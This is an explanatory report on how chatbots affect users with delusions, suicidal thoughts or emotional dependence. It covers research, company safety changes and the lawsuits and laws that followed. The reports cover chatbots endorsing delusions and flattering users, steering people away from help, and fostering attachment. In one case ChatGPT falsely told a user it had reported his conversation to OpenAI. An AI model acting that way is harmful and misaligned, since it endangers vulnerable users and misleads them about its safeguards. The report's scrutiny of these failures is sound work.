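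| Chatbot | Delusion-related posters | Same group, chatbot given the score | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.019 | −0.013 |
| Llama-8B | +0.018 | −0.019 | −0.014 |
| Qwen-8B | +0.020 | −0.017 | −0.012 |

Chatbots without the score often explored the user's suspicions. When one simulated user claimed that a website's moderators were targeting him, one of these chatbots asked whether he had noticed other signs of being watched. A chatbot with the score replied that it could not confirm what the moderators intended, and offered to explain how moderation usually works. This is encouraging because the method requires no retraining and produced a similar change in all three models.

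It is less clear why it worked. The instruction contained the words "delusion score", which may have made the chatbot more careful whatever the number was. Giving it random scores would show whether the number mattered. The researchers also used the same classifier to guide the chatbot and measure the result. If a chatbot steered a frightened man towards discussing website rules, his score would fall even if he still believed that the moderators were after him. Shimgekar and colleagues therefore claim only to have reduced delusion-related language.

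The classifier may also partly detect subject matter. Some of the forums were about daydreaming or feeling detached from reality, and people who feel detached often know that the world has not changed. Its 94% precision would not carry over to ordinary users, because about half the test posts came from the delusion-related forums. If the classifier made errors at the same rate in a population where 0.07% of people were affected, only about 1% to 3% of its flags would be correct, depending on which reported accuracy figure is used.

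Those errors would do less harm here than in a police referral, since a wrongly flagged user would only get a more cautious reply. But the score is a guess about someone's mental health. The researchers want companies to tell users what they infer and get their consent, though a person who fears surveillance might find that notice alarming.

### Recognising distress without acting on it

A model may also fail to use what it detects. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations in which a simulated user was distressed with matching ones in which the same user was also deluded. The 30 fictional users shared features with 40 publicly reported cases. Over 16 turns, each user moved from casual conversation to mild and then moderate distress, and finally wrote about suicide, self-harm or harming others. The delusions involved a conscious AI, emotional dependence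 on AI or a spiritual mission.

The researchers asked the models to assess the user's distress before replying. In the last four turns, the models recognised distress about equally well whether or not the user had delusions. They identified moderate distress in 88% to 99% of messages from users with delusions and in 94% to 100% of messages from users without delusions.

Their normal replies, written without that assessment, differed much more. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, referred the user to outside help at least once during the dangerous final phase in 66% of conversations without delusions, but in only 22% of conversations with delusions. For Qwen3-30B, the shares were 37% and 11%. Llama-3.1-8B also referred deluded users less often than other users, while three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B, referred them more often. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed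 a delusion in fewer than 5% of replies to deluded users, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for the other three models.

Weaker models were less likely to refer deluded users to help after accepting their stories for several turns. In conversations without delusions, such agreement was associated with slightly more referrals. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each unchallenged claim makes it harder for the model to stop going along with the story later. The correlation does not prove this, because more elaborate delusions may lead models both to agree more and to make fewer referrals.

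Asking the four open models to assess distress before every reply made them less likely to assist with or overlook harm in ordinary conversations, but not when the user was deluded. Summarising the conversation first made referrals less common and may have led the models to endorse more delusions. This is worrying for chat applications that replace old messages with summaries, because a summary can repeat a delusion as if it were fact.

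The most effective method was to ask the model whether the user was deluded and have it write a recommendation for how to respond. This reduced endorsement of delusions, although referrals did not fully return to the level in conversations without delusions. The models were unreliable at detecting delusions. OLMo missed 80% of the deluded users' messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly marked 62% of the other users' messages as delusional. The comparison between methods is also imperfect because each simulated user reacted to the model's replies, so the conversations soon diverged.

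When Aquilina and colleagues had a chatbot assess delusion without writing a recommendation, its endorsements did not clearly decrease. In the DelusionScore study, Shimgekar and colleagues used a separate classifier instead of the chatbot's own judgement, and the classifier's score alone was enough to change the conversations. Shimgekar and colleagues scored the user's language, whereas Aquilina and colleagues graded the chatbot's replies. A useful next test would combine a separate classifier with specific instructions on how to respond, then grade both the user's language and the chatbot's replies.

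## Design changes to general-purpose chatbots

A company that detects distress in a chat can interrupt the user, have a different model write the reply, or alert someone outside the conversation. Since August 2025, OpenAI has tried all three in ChatGPT. It has also retrained its main model, withdrawn GPT-4o and launched a mode for teenagers. Most of the published results come from the companies, but outside testers have checked several measures.

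### Break reminders

In August 2025 OpenAI began showing users reminders to take a break during long sessions, and it later made them more frequent for teenagers. Some laws now require reminders of this kind. A reminder does not cut anyone off in the middle of a crisis, as Microsoft's turn limits can, but a user absorbed in a conversation can quickly dismiss it.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for children, sent ChatGPT nearly 2,000 prompts from teenage accounts in August and September 2026 and saw only two reminders (*ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Both appeared in single chats of more than 150 messages, or about an hour and a half of use. Testers who spread close to 400 prompts across different chats in three-hour sessions received none.

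The two reminders suggest that ChatGPT measures the length of a chat rather than the time a person has spent, though two are too few to be sure. If so, most of the conversations in the logs of the 19 harmed users would not trigger a reminder, since the median chat had 14 messages. Allan Brooks would probably have received many reminders, but they might not have stopped him, since he was already skipping meals to continue.

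Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that, according to OpenAI, fewer than 2% of teenage users spent more than three consecutive hours on ChatGPT. Reminders matter most for this group. OpenAI could count how many of them close the app after a reminder, but its launch announcement for the teenage mode doesn't include that number.

### Switching models in the middle of a chat

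On 2 September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. By the end of the month it was testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applies to one message at a time and that ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask (quoted in Willison, 2025).

If a user who has chosen GPT-4o writes that life is pointless, GPT-5 may answer that message and GPT-4o the next one. GPT-5's careful reply stays in the context window along with all of GPT-4o's earlier replies, and any of them may influence what GPT-4o writes next. DelusionEval tested a similar handover, and GPT-5.4 rarely endorsed a delusion when it continued the old chats.

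Turley was responding to "strong reactions" from people who used GPT-4o. They had chosen that model for its manner, but a different model replied when they wrote about something personal. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for months could take the sudden change of tone as a rejection. Users could also fairly object that they learned of the switch only if they asked, since the measure depends on trust.

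It is hard to tell how much routing helped. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that substandard replies about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65%, but this figure combines the effects of the retrained model and "additional safeguards".

### The October 2025 retraining

OpenAI deployed the retrained version of GPT-5 on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies and advising on the approach. The company then measured the change in three ways.

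| Subject | Estimated fall in substandard replies in real use | Replies that met OpenAI's rules in automated tests, August version and new version | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 27% and 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% and 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | about 80% | 50% and 97% | 42% |

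The automated tests showed the largest improvements. On psychosis and mania, failures fell by 89%, from 73 in 100 to 8 in 100. But OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to define a good reply, so these tests mainly measure how well the model learned the guides. The clinicians' judgements are better evidence of quality. Their smaller percentages do not contradict the automated results, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, not the August version of GPT-5.

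OpenAI's announcement does not give the starting rate of undesired replies, so a fall of 39% could mean a drop from 50 in 100 to about 30, or from 10 in 100 to about 6. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and some of that agreement would have occurred by chance.

Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5's replies through the API became much safer between August and October 2025. The timing matches that of the improvement, which gives it some independent support, although they could not see what OpenAI had changed.

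OpenAI claims more than 95% reliability in long conversations, but the accompanying chart covers difficult conversations in which a user asks for instructions for suicide or self-harm, so the test seems to have measured mainly whether the model withheld them. In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4 did not become measurably more likely to facilitate harm as the conversation grew longer, but it more often failed to discourage self-harm. A model can therefore keep refusing dangerous requests for hundreds of messages while it gradually stops urging the user to get help.

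OpenAI also published an example of a good reply to a delusion. In it, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The chatbot tells him plainly that no aircraft can do this, offers exercises to calm him, suggests talking to a doctor or a friend, and mentions a crisis line. It ends with "Let's keep talking," which offers a terrified person company but also prolongs the chat. The two GPT-5.1 models responded in much the same way in the 30-day test by Sterna and colleagues.

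In May 2026 OpenAI added "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges over time. OpenAI reported that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without them, so the summaries probably don't make ordinary chats much worse. They cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they would not apply to someone in Brooks's position.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open set of tests that covers everyday troubles as well as emergencies and was developed with more than 80 licensed experts. The tests may make it easier for outsiders to check later models.

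### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Retraining GPT-5 did little for people who preferred GPT-4o. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but many paying users protested and it restored the model for them within days. It withdrew GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could be several hundred thousand people.

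The safety argument for withdrawing GPT-4o is good. In DelusionEval, GPT-4o endorsed delusions far more often than GPT-5.4 and discouraged self-harm less than half as often.

Users who objected described losing a companion, and many argued that adults should be able to choose the model they talk to. Their distress deserves to be taken seriously, whatever one thinks a language model is. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used warmer chatbots were sadder when an ordinary conversation ended, even though they could return the next day. Losing a chatbot permanently would probably hurt more, and the people most attached to GPT-4o may have had the fewest friends to turn to.

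Keeping the model would have left those people with the chatbot most likely to reinforce a delusion. A company could reduce the harm of a withdrawal by announcing it months ahead and offering help to the heaviest users. A survey before and after the date would show how they fared. The withdrawal did not remove the underlying danger. More than six weeks afterward, Mathias Habib allegedly asked ChatGPT whether he should end his life.

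### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after it was sued by Adam Raine's parents, who had not known that he was suicidal. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can block ChatGPT during set hours and turn off features such as voice mode and memory, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. The parent may also receive an alert if the teenager's messages suggest serious danger. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content first and that the company aims to alert parents within an hour.

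Critics object that this leaves the work to parents. Consumer Reports points out that a teenager can open a new account with a different email address, or use ChatGPT without logging in. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues that experience with social media suggests most families never adopt such controls or don't understand them. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, the children's advocate Josh Golin asked how many chats OpenAI flags for human review each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each.

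Adults can arrange something similar for themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 7 May, describes an option to name one adult whom the company may alert. That person has a week to accept. If an automated system later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team, which aims to review cases within an hour, then decides whether to send the contact a short message that leaves out what the user wrote.

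The option could have brought a friend or relative to Zane Shamblin hours before he died, if he had enrolled and the reviewers had been quick. It would have done less for Stein-Erik Soelberg or Jonathan Gavalas. Both had allegedly come to see a parent as part of a conspiracy, and users can remove a contact at any time. The option also covers only self-harm, so a delusion alone would not trigger a message. OpenAI's announcement, published on the day of the launch, contains no evidence that the option works.

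### A test of the parental alerts

Common Sense Media tested what triggers an alert to a parent. Its testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and posed as teenagers who had suicidal thoughts, self-harmed or had an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert, although the danger was explicit from the first few exchanges.

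Four alerts arrived during Common Sense Media's wider testing, which ran for weeks. Two came before OpenAI launched its teenage mode in August 2026, one three hours and one three days after the first crisis message. Two came after the launch, both within an hour. None gave the time of the conversation that prompted it. The organisation concluded from this pattern that alerts seem to depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is.

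OpenAI offered another explanation in a statement to Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), arguing that most of the testing may have ended before alerts could work. It told the testers that two accounts need to be linked for about three hours first. The organisation checked and found that some accounts had been linked for longer than three hours and others for less, but it does not say how many were in each group.

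The accounts that produced alerts had long histories, but they had also been linked for a long time, so the test can't show which of the two mattered. A better test would be to link a new account, leave it unused for a day, and then send one explicit message. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links an account because a child is in trouble that evening would get no alerts for the first three hours. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help page only after the test.

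Alerts can also do harm. One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and the tester wrote that the father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The assessment counts the missing alert as a failure, but for a real girl in that situation, an alert to her father might be dangerous. Human reviewers could notice this risk if they had the time, but they would also need someone else to contact.

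ChatGPT told a tester using a linked account that it would not contact parents, although alerts were available on that account. It had earlier told Brooks, falsely, that it had reported his conversation to OpenAI. In both cases, the model had no access to the safety system it described.

### Predicting a user's age

Many of OpenAI's protections for teenagers work only if the company knows that the user is a teenager. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors has the same weakness. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would automatically place users in its under-18 version if a model judged them to be minors. The model estimates each user's age from the age they stated, how long they have had the account, when they use it and what they discuss. Adults placed in the under-18 version by mistake can leave it by verifying their age through an outside service.

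Common Sense Media's testers registered several ChatGPT accounts as 19-year-olds, then spent seven days posing as 13-year-olds. They stated this younger age and sent about 1,000 prompts about middle-school homework, puberty and lifts from their parents. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that they were 13 but never moved an account to the teenage version.

OpenAI told Fried (2026), for *Not safe for kids*, that it deliberately relies on several signals and may need up to two weeks to decide whether a user is a minor. The test therefore ended halfway through that period. A single statement of age is also weak evidence, since an adult may be joking or writing for a child. But mistaking a child for an adult is the more serious error. An adult can verify his age to have the restrictions lifted, while a 13-year-old in crisis may go two weeks with only the weaker extra protections that OpenAI says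 it applies while it decides.

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had strengthened age prediction, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI brought these measures together on 18 August 2026 in ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, classifiers and settings that it applies to teenagers' accounts, rather than a separate model. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised stronger protections, alerts about eating disorders, study tools and more careful limits on intimacy. Under its rules, the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

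Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts in July and early August, so it could repeat the same prompts after the launch. Three psychiatrists had judged in advance that replies to 201 of its 390 mental health prompts should refer the user to help. The table shows what the replies to those 201 prompts contained.

| Content of the reply | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
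| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The assessment's headline finding is that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals. This refers to the 26% of replies after the new mode's launch that contained none of the three resources. The figure was 23% before the launch, a difference of about six prompts, so most of this failing predates the new mode.

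The drop in hotline referrals was larger and varied by subject. The share of ChatGPT's replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. The organisation's clinicians also considered much of the advice sound. Telling a teenager to talk to a parent may do more good than giving a hotline number, if the parent is safe to talk to.

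According to Fried, OpenAI responded that its own, larger data show more hotline information appearing for users under 18 over the same period. Both results could be right, because a total can rise when more teenagers are in distress or when the chatbot offers hotlines unnecessarily. Common Sense Media also found that ChatGPT gave crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder, none of which the psychiatrists thought required them. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would have to publish the share of cases warranting a referral in which ChatGPT made one.

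The chatbot also asked far fewer questions. Before the launch, nearly all replies to the 201 prompts contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was safe. Afterwards, 13% did. When a tester wrote that a friend had said goodbye and stopped answering, the reply did not ask where the friend was. OpenAI may have removed questions because they can prolong a chat, but a person in crisis may take a list of instructions as a dismissal. The replies still invited teenagers to continue. One reply, to a tester who described symptoms of psychosis, ended, "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing."

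ChatGPT refused all the explicit requests for romantic or sexual role-play, but it was less careful about attachment. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to it too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me," as it had before the launch. Another tester described not sleeping for three days and hearing voices, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget everything. ChatGPT recommended talking to an adult, but also said it had removed the disclosures from memory. If it did, a later chat would start without the warning signs that the safety summaries are meant to carry forward.

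Common Sense Media rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it fixes the problems. The comparison does not fully support that verdict. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new mode may not have caused the differences, and the testers did not measure how often their graders agreed. The group's institute receives part of its money from the OpenAI Foundation, according to Engadget, so it had no obvious financial reason to be harsh. The results show that several protections did not work as a parent would expect, but not whether teenagers are safer with this version than with an ordinary adult account, which many would use if OpenAI shut them out.

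### Reminders and endings in Claude

In 2025, Anthropic's Claude application began attaching a hidden reminder to the user's message when a conversation grew long. The reminder told Claude to avoid flattery and to watch for signs of mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality. This is a sensible response, because instructions given at the start of a conversation can lose influence as it continues.

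Users complained that Claude turned cold in the middle of harmless work or started to question their mental health. Their complaints were reasonable, because length alone triggered the note and most people who have long conversations are not deluded. Such a reply may only irritate a novelist, but someone who has just described a real trauma could find it cruel. The note would affect fewer people by mistake if it appeared only in long conversations that also showed signs of delusion.

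Since August 2025 some Claude models have also been able to end a conversation after persistent abuse. Anthropic introduced this mainly out of concern for the model's possible welfare, and told Claude not to use it when someone might be about to hurt themselves or others. This exception addresses the main objection to abrupt endings, which is that they can leave a person alone in a crisis. OpenAI's changes of October 2026 allow ChatGPT to end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence, and to pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Ending a chat stops the chatbot from adding to a violent plan, but it also removes a chance to talk the user out of it. Pausing an account may not keep a user off ChatGPT, since people can have more than one. Jesse Van Rootselaar had a second account after OpenAI banned her first.

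In December 2025 Anthropic reported a test similar to DelusionEval. It took real conversations between users and older Claude models about suicide, self-harm and other mental health troubles, and had newer models continue them. Some of the older models had replied badly, so the test also measured how well the newer ones recovered from those mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 replied appropriately in roughly seven cases out of ten, about twice the rate of Opus 4.1. Anthropic chose the conversations for their difficulty and graded the replies itself, so the rate is weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary chats.

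### Outside tests of Claude and Gemini

Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford laboratory tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in November 2025, weeks after Gavalas died. All four had improved on explicit talk of suicide but still consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions in young people. This is a serious gap for Gemini because little of what Gavalas allegedly discussed with it in his first weeks concerned suicide.

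Google also has weaker results in newer tests than its rivals do. In DelusionEval, Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.7. Neither test compared Gemini before and after Joel Gavalas sued in March 2026, so neither can show whether Google improved it in response. Researchers could base a more specific test on the lawsuit. They could give the current Gemini a history in which it has played a captive, conscious wife, have the user write that he is afraid to die, and see whether it drops the role.

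## Lawsuits and legal duties

OpenAI, Google and Character.AI made most of these design changes voluntarily, often soon after a lawsuit. A court could order such changes or make a company pay for past harm, but American courts have not yet decided whether a chatbot's maker is liable for a user's death. California, New York and China have set rules for companion chatbots.

### Product, service or speech

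Under American product liability law, a manufacturer can owe compensation for injuries from a defective product even if nobody was careless, but this rule generally does not cover services or ideas. Families therefore describe ChatGPT as a product and its sycophancy as a design defect, while OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, frames the question as whether chatbots are more like books, which consumer protection law generally does not cover, or blenders, which a manufacturer has to make safe.

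In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death. Lawyers disagree about whether she also found the chatbot to be a product. National Law Review reports that she did, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, describes the question as still open. Her order lies between these readings, because it treats Character.AI as a product only as far as the claims concern the app's design, not the ideas its characters express. Weak age checks are clearly a matter of design, but a chatbot's declaration of love is harder to classify because it is an expression that the design makes likely.

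Character.AI also relied on the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, including damages awards by courts. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that early stage. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, argues that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output. If he is right, most claims, including negligence, would fail unless a family could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence.

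Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the New York Times that the protected speech belongs to the people who build a chatbot, much as a book's contents belong to its author. The comparison is imperfect because nobody at OpenAI chose the replies to Zane Shamblin the way an author chooses each sentence. The company's staff did choose how to reward the model in training, but rewarding replies that earn a thumbs-up looks more like tuning a product than expressing an opinion.

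Companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. According to National Law Review, this defence is very unlikely to succeed. It is weaker for a chatbot company than for a social network because the company's own model writes the replies.

A social media case suggests how judges might separate design from content. On 9 June 2026, a California judge upheld a jury's verdict that Meta and YouTube were liable for harm to a young user. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content". Meta expects an appeals court to overturn the ruling.

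This distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot. A court can consider Instagram's endless scrolling without judging any post, but a chatbot's flattery exists only in its words. Families may do better with claims about memory, age checks or a failure to act on a classifier's flags, because a company can address all of these without barring the chatbot from expressing any particular idea.

In January 2026, Character.AI, its two founders and Google moved to settle Garcia's case and others, including *Montoya v. Character Technologies*. As a result, no appeals court will review Conway's order in Garcia's case, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

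### Duty and causation

A family that cannot use product liability law can still sue for negligence. It has to show that the company owed the user a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused the harm as a result. The 377 flags on Adam Raine's messages could help show that OpenAI could foresee the danger. But American law does not usually require a company to rescue someone, or to warn others about him, unless there is a special relationship, such as the one between a therapist and a patient. Families can avoid this limit if they show that the chatbot's replies created or increased the danger.

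The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, sued OpenAI a year later. They allege that ChatGPT advised him on combining drugs and that this was unauthorised practice of medicine. Their complaint cites a California law that bars AI companies from arguing in their defence that a chatbot caused harm autonomously, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026). OpenAI responded that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it continues to improve safety.

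A family claiming defective design may also need to show that a safer alternative was feasible at the time. GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o in DelusionEval, but OpenAI released it only after Raine, Shamblin and Soelberg had died, so this result offers limited help. A test of GPT-4o against other models available at the time would be better evidence, as would internal records of safeguards that OpenAI had built but not used.

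Causation may be the hardest part to prove. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to blame others for a suicide because they treated it as the person's own independent act. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death and points to his long history of suicidal thoughts. Goldman thinks that in most of these cases, trying to "reverse-engineer a single cause is just not possible". Under California law, however, a jury can hold a defendant liable if its conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, even if illness or isolation also contributed.

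Randomised experiments can support a general claim that flattery changes people's judgement, but a jury also needs evidence about the person in the case. Messages in which the chatbot steered that person away from help would be the most useful. If the full log confirms that ChatGPT talked Raine out of leaving something for his family to find, his parents can point to a particular lost chance of rescue. The effect of months of sympathetic replies is much harder to trace.

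Whether a claim succeeds can also depend on the type of injury. In December 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because the state's product liability law requires physical injury, Mondaq reports. A chatbot user who lost weeks to a false belief but suffered no physical harm might have their claim dismissed under the same rule. The ruling does not bind courts in California, where Allan Brooks is suing.

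### The joined California cases and the Soelberg ruling

In February 2026, the Superior Court in San Francisco ordered 12 cases against OpenAI, including the Raine and Shamblin suits, to proceed together as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. One judge can now handle the questions the cases share, but the order does not decide whether any of the families' claims are valid.

The lawyers' motion to join the cases described eight, five of which concern deaths. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), four rely on a criminal statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Shamblin's family also alleges manslaughter. The families are using these criminal laws in civil suits through negligence per se, a doctrine that lets a court presume carelessness when a defendant breaks a law meant to prevent that kind of harm.

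The word "deliberately" is a serious obstacle because the families would probably have to show that a person intended any encouragement in the chat. The law against blaming an autonomous chatbot removes a defence, but it does not provide evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended a suicide.

The estate of Suzanne Adams is suing as part of the San Francisco group, while the estate of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal suit, arguing that the two overlapped. Legal Newsline reports that he refused on 13 April 2026. Seeborg reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions and violence that led to Adams's death was not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm that led to Soelberg's death, but he did not rule on either question. Both suits continue, so two courts could draw different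 conclusions from the same chats.

OpenAI is also contesting three federal suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable when a criminal uses factual information from the chatbot (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and by 25 November OpenAI had again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). A ruling on those motions could come well before a jury hears any of the California cases.

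### The states sue OpenAI

Florida filed the first state suit on 1 June 2026, against OpenAI and Sam Altman. In the press release *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General accuses them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children. The state wants damages and an end to these practices. Its prosecutors are separately conducting a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's exchanges with the Florida State gunman. By mid-June, a coalition of attorneys general was also investigating OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating.

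On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Arizona's attorney general is a Democrat and the other seven are Republicans (Common Dreams, *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*), so concern about chatbots is bipartisan. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states share the same counsel and that large passages of the complaints are identical, so the complaints do not represent eight independent investigations.

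In these suits, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading the public, and parents in particular, about how safe ChatGPT was. They cite delusions, suicides, violence and bad medical advice, and describe sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways of building dependence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. According to *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Report, the states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want a court to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

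Texas sued later in October under its own consumer protection law, according to The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). Oregon followed on 17 November with a claim for at least $2.035 billion. Its suit alleges misleading statements, undisclosed safety problems, unfair marketing to children, negligence, unjust profit and public nuisance, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG takes action against Open AI* (2026). Attorney General Dan Rayfield told Oregon Public Broadcasting that no specific incident in the state had prompted the suit, as KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reported. The sum is based on the number of Oregon children who use or could use ChatGPT, according to an article on Freedom Bunker.

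Consumer protection claims have a practical advantage over the families' suits because a state seeking penalties for deception can focus on whether OpenAI's promises were true, without proving why a particular person died. Oregon cites Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens, which is better evidence that OpenAI's protections fell short than that the new mode made children less safe. The state's negligence and nuisance claims still depend on harm, so it will face the same dispute as the families over what caused that harm.

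In response to the states, OpenAI said it would keep building safeguards with experts. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri added that the company supports policies that apply "to the entire AI industry and not just one company". This is a fair point about lawsuits, which bind only the companies involved.

Congress could set rules for the whole industry, but Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach called it "foolish" to wait for Congress to act. He said in October 2026 that the vast majority of the more than 150 bills introduced there had not reached a committee vote, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026). Kobach was defending his decision to sue, and his count does not show how many of the bills concern companion chatbots. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces national consumer protection law, opened an inquiry in September 2025 into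 how companies evaluate the safety of these chatbots and limit harm to children. Such an inquiry gathers information and does not accuse a company of breaking the law.

### Three laws on companion chatbots

California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The provisions shown for China come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft, and the final text may differ in detail.

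| | California's SB 243 | New York's companion law | China's 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 | 15 July 2026 (final rules) |
| Chatbots covered | Those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Those that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a personal dialogue | Public services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users |
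| Timed reminders | Every three hours, for users the company knows are minors: take a break, and the chatbot is not human | At the start, though no more than once a day, and every three hours, for all users: the chatbot is not human | After two hours of continuous use, for all users: take a break |
| Crisis protocol | Prevent content about suicide and self-harm, refer users at risk to crisis services, and publish the protocol | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and refer users to crisis services | Have a person take over when a user explicitly raises suicide or self-harm, and alert a guardian or emergency contact |
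| Reporting | Yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 | None | Safety assessments to the regulator, for example at one million registered users |
| Penalties | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Warnings, orders to correct problems and suspension of the service |

Character.AI and Replika easily fit the two American definitions. ChatGPT is harder to classify, although many of the worst cases involved it rather than a companion app. New York excludes systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so OpenAI could argue that New York's law does not apply to ChatGPT. California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, and it excludes productivity tools only if they are used solely for productivity. ChatGPT therefore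 seems more likely to fall under California's law, but a court may have to decide.

A Californian can sue without waiting for an official to act but has to show an injury that resulted from the violation, while New York's attorney general can act before anyone is hurt. New York's penalty of $15,000 a day is small for OpenAI, though it could matter to the maker of a small companion app.

### Reminders and the causes of harm

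A reminder after three hours would miss most of the conversations in the 19 harmed users' logs, as OpenAI's own reminders would. It would also come too late to prevent manipulation that begins within a few messages. Under New York's rule, Brooks would have received at most about 100 timed reminders in more than 5,000 exchanges.

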